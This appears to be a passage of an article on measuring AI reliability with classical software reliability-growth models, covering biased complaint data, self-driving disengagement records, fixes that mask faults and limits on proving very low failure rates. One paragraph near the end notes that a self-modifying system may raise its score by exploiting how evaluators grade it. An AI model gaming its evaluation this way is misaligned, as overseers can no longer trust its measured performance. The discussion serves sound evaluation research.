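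| Week | Failures | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 52 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |

Weekly reports fall as t^(−0.3), so cumulative reports grow as t^0.7. An analyst who fits Crow's model will get a β of 0.7, a textbook case of reliability growth, for a chatbot that hasn't improved. More data won't help, because a longer series only makes the analyst surer of the wrong answer. More generally,

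β estimated from reports = true β − 0.3

If the true β were 1.2, failures would more than double over the year, while weekly reports would still fall by about a third.

The Goel–Okumoto model is open to the same mistake. If the reporting rate falls by 5% each week because users tire of reporting, the chatbot will draw about 2,000 reports in total, however long people use it. Fitted to these reports, the model would imply that the chatbot started with about 2,000 faults and that almost all of them are gone.

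Reporting can fade for several ordinary reasons. People who complained twice and got no reply don't write a third time. Others learn to rephrase a question or check the answer, and no longer think the failure worth mentioning. News coverage stops, or a redesign hides the feedback button in a menu. The users harmed most may cancel their subscriptions. Dividing reports by the number of conversations corrects for reduced use, but not for reduced willingness to report.

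A random audit can show whether the halving of complaints reflects a real improvement. If the chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000 in week 1, reviewers who read 100,000 random conversations from that week will find about 100 failures. In another 100,000 from week 10, they will find about 100 again if the chatbot hasn't improved, or about 50 if its failure rate has halved, a drop too large to be explained by chance. With only 20,000 conversations each time, the same improvement would lower the count from about 20 to 10, which could be due to chance.

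If the users with the riskiest questions have left, the audit will show a real fall in failures per conversation even though the model is no better. To check for this, the company should also put one fixed set of questions to the old and new versions. If both fail equally often on those questions, the fall came from the change in users.

### Self-driving test cars, 2017 to 2019

The best public data for trying out these models on an AI system come from California's self-driving test cars. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, put the files in a public repository. The records, which are also behind the earlier comparison of Waymo and Zoox, cover 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, at four companies in the two years from December 2017. The data are now seven years old, so they can demonstrate the method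 but don't describe today's cars.

Min, Hong, King and Meeker had already modeled the data car by car in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). They fitted several growth curves, including one that assumes no particular formula. They also fitted a version that allows some cars to be more prone to disengagement than others. They found that reliability improved at some of the companies.

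Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same files in 2026 with a simpler model, which adds up each company's disengagements by month:

expected disengagements = miles × e^(α + s × month)

The slope s is the trend, so a negative slope means fewer disengagements per mile as the months pass. The table converts the slopes and their standard errors into monthly percentage changes.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Overdispersion |
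|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

A 7% monthly decline would have cut Cruise's rate by about four fifths over the two years. Pony AI's rate fell faster. Waymo's and Zoox's rates show no clear trend. Waymo had the lowest rate over the full two years, and Zoox had driven too few miles for a reliable estimate. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

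The intervals are this wide because of the overdispersion shown in the last column. To measure it, an analyst squares the difference between each month's actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count, adds up the results and divides the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If disengagements were independent, the result would be close to 1. It was about 2 for Waymo and 3 for Pony AI, perhaps because some months had harder routes or a different mix of cars.

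Extra variation makes a trend less certain, because a few unusual months can tilt the line. The analyst corrects for it by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the overdispersion, which raises Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's slope of −0.021 was almost two standard errors below zero before the correction, just short of the usual threshold for a real trend, but is only 1.3 below afterwards. Waymo's 224 disengagements contain about as much information as 110 independent ones, and Pony AI's 43 about as much as 14. Pony AI's slope is steep enough that its improvement survives the correction, but the company should be careful about announcing the exact size of that improvement because the estimate rests on so few effective events.

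The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain the variation. If Cruise moved its cars to easier streets in 2019, its rate would fall even if the software hadn't improved. The monthly totals also don't show differences between individual cars or which fixes the companies made, so they can't show that any particular fix worked.

A disengagement is also partly a human decision. Test drivers who come to trust a car may take over less often, and dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a takeover isn't counted. Fading customer complaints pose the same problem. Pan and colleagues add that collisions, which are rarer and more serious, don't belong in the same total.

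### What counts as a repair

Growth models were designed for repairs in which an engineer finds a weak part, replaces it and leaves everything else alone. Pan and colleagues sensibly treat retraining or a new policy as the repair of an AI system, but such repairs often violate the models' assumptions.

A repair can add faults. Most growth models assume that every fix succeeds, or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini thought this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and the earlier record contains no information about the newest fix. Retraining is an especially imprecise repair, since it can change a model's answers on subjects the engineers never considered. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers attacked an image classifier with subtly altered pictures and retrained it during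 the attacks. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, instead of rising steadily as a growth curve implies.

Retraining might eliminate the double-dose advice, which had caused ten failures per million conversations, but make the chatbot confuse two antibiotics eight times per million. Complaints about double doses would stop, and the chart for that category would look like a complete success, even though the combined failure rate had fallen by only 20%. A company that judges the fix only by those complaints will miss this, so it also needs to audit failures of every kind.

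A repair may also suppress a symptom and leave the fault in place. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins did this, and so did a workaround at Anthropic that hid a compiler bug for eight months, until engineers removed the workaround. If a company blocks the phrase "take two tablets", the chatbot may tell the next user to double the dose. A month without the old complaint is weak evidence that the fix worked if the complaint was about the wording. To test the fix, engineers need questions they didn't use while developing it, and they have to judge the answers by their meaning.

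Changes in usage can also change the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot toy fails in one short conversation in 100,000 and one long conversation in 1,000. If long conversations fall from 10% to 5% of the total, the overall failure rate drops from 10.9 to about 6 per 100,000, a 45% reduction without any fix. The analyst can remove this effect by calculating both periods' rates for the same mix of long and short conversations. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability in one setting doesn't predict its reliability in another.

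The failures may not be independent either. A self-driving car's camera may deliver a poor image, which leads the software to overlook a vehicle and then misjudge the car's own position on the road. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such chains by injecting errors into a simulated car. The log may contain three errors with one cause, and it doesn't show which errors arose on their own and which came from an earlier stage. Repairing the camera could then eliminate all three errors and look like three successful fixes.

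Finally, time may be a poor measure of exposure. Zheng and colleagues suggest that for generative AI, an overall error rate on the required tasks often makes more sense than a time to failure. An error rate works well for comparing two versions on a fixed test, but Pan and colleagues point out that a system that modifies itself may raise its score by exploiting how evaluators grade it. They would treat each self-modification as a separate repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures in use.

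Their proposal still lacks data. The repository contains no field records of language-model agents, and Pan and colleagues know of no public collection that records agents' failures along with their exposure, versions and repairs. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can yet check whether any growth curve fits a deployed agent.

### The Goel–Okumoto curve for agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel–Okumoto curve from a simple model of an AI agent. At each step the agent finishes its task with probability μ, fails for good with probability ε, or carries on. The chance that it has succeeded within d steps is

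[μ / (μ + ε)] × [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

As both probabilities shrink, with failure becoming negligible compared with success, and the number of steps grows to match, the expression approaches 1 − e^(−μd). This is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a equal to 1.

The approximation is close when failures are rare. If the agent has a 1% chance of finishing at each step and a 0.01% chance of failing, the exact formula gives a 63.1% chance of success within 100 steps, and the limit gives 63.2%. If the chance of failing is also 1%, the exact answer is 43%, and the limit is badly wrong. The paper recommends the exact formula when failures are common.

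The mathematics is correct, but this curve measures something different from Goel and Okumoto's. Theirs counts the faults that engineers find and remove over months of use, while this one gives the chance that an unchanged agent completes a single task by a certain step. Nobody repairs anything in the model, and a equals 1 because every task eventually succeeds, so it does not represent a number of faults.

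The paper suggests that the limit explains when the classical estimators are meaningful for agents' records. That may be true for predicting how long tasks take, but it doesn't justify using the Goel–Okumoto model to judge whether fixes work. The supporting tests used simulated records, including some generated by the kind of process the paper assumes. The derivation covers only an agent with one working state, so it doesn't distinguish planning from searching or waiting for a tool.

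### Adams and the 5,000-year faults

The Goel–Okumoto model treats all faults as equally likely to appear, but in 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published evidence that their rates differ greatly. He estimated how often individual faults caused problems in nine large software products and sorted the faults into eight classes by rate. Littlewood (2000) reprints the table in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. In every product, about a third of the faults belonged to the rarest class, where a fault would cause a problem about once in 5,000 years of use.

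The rates allow a further calculation. For one of the nine products, the percentages and average times are:

| Average time before a fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
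| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fixing the most frequent 1.9% of faults would prevent about two thirds of the failures, while fixing the rarest third would prevent less than 1%. Frequent faults also tend to appear first, so engineers progress quickly at the start and then slow down as the remaining faults become harder to find and less worth fixing.

Littlewood and Strigini show reliability improving more slowly as testing continues on a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model put the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Total running time had grown almost 12 times, but reliability had grown less than four times. At that pace, each further doubling of reliability requires nearly four times as much total testing.

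Late fixes can do harm. Littlewood and Strigini, citing Adams, report that some large systems reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. For example, if a fix removes a fault that causes one failure per million uses, but has a 1% chance of adding one that causes 100 per million, it leaves the expected failure rate unchanged. Adams concluded that installing fixes in advance helps mostly by removing a small number of frequent faults that users find early.

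Adams's results suggest that complaints about an AI product will normally fall steeply at first, even though many rare faults probably remain. But his 5,000-year figure is the wait for a single customer. If each of a chatbot's 900 million users would encounter a fault once in 5,000 years, the fault would cause 180,000 failures a year, or about 500 a day. IBM could reasonably leave such a fault alone until a customer ran into it, but a chatbot company can't assume that a fault is unimportant because each user is unlikely to encounter it, especially if the failure is dangerous. Adams's classes measure only how often a fault appears, not how much damage it does.

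It is also uncertain how well Adams's table applies to language models. A fault in a conventional program is a particular mistake in the code, which an engineer can correct. A language model's tendency to give bad advice may have no single location, and its failures may not divide into distinct faults. Nobody appears to have published a similar table for a deployed chatbot. A company with complete logs and a good audit could make one by listing the chatbot's known faults and estimating how often each occurs.

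### Why a clean record proves so little

Data from before the last fix describe a different version of the program. Littlewood recommends the cautious course of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the uses since the fix, which means the count restarts after every fix. To be 99% confident that the program fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, an engineer then needs about 4,600 uses without a failure, or about 46,000 for one in 10,000. This is the rule of three with 99% confidence instead of the usual 95%.

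Past success with fixes helps less than a company might hope. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous applications. Someone who began with no opinion about it should put the chance of another success at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If the same reasoning applies to repairs, a team whose last eight fixes all worked should still allow a 10% chance that the ninth will fail.

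Their best-known result concerns the future of a program that has run without failure for a time t₀. If the observer has no other information, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running as long again without one, and only a 9% chance of running ten times as long. Regulators have required some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch such a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will run another billion without one. Better statistics can't make up for this lack of evidence. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and claims it will run for a million without failure must have been almost convinced of that before testing.

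Some products are extraordinarily reliable, but people learn this only after many customers have used them for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They note that this was before the large outage of January 15, 1990. AT&T traced that outage to a flaw in a recent software update, whereas the years of good service had been evidence about the old software.

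According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, even though it notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Chatbots accumulate use much faster than aircraft. At 100 million conversations a week, a company could collect three billion in 30 weeks, enough for 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a billion contains a failure, if none is found. But somebody would have to check every conversation and recognize every failure. If the company relies on complaints instead, and users report 0.5% of failures, it needs 6,000 weeks, or 115 years. It would also have to leave the model unchanged for the whole period.

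Simulation is faster still. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier work but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. They wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and that the doubt had moved to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each result is correct. For a chatbot, these are often simulated users and an AI judge. The three million clean tests needed to rule out failure rates above one per million are enough only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a fifth of them, the tests rule out rates above five per million. If it has the same wrong belief about a medicine as the chatbot, the tests rule out nothing about that medicine, no matter how many the company runs.

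A more practical answer is to avoid depending on a very low failure rate. Littlewood describes the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up a primary system with 100,000 lines of code. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to argue that it contains no design faults at all. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, and the two are independent in this respect, the chance that both fail is at most

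0.0001 × 0.01 = one in a million

Nobody could have shown that figure by testing the whole system. The office agent could have a similar backup if a separate program moved every deleted file to a folder the agent can't empty. A second language model reviewing each deletion is a weaker safeguard, because a request that confuses one model may well confuse the other. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.
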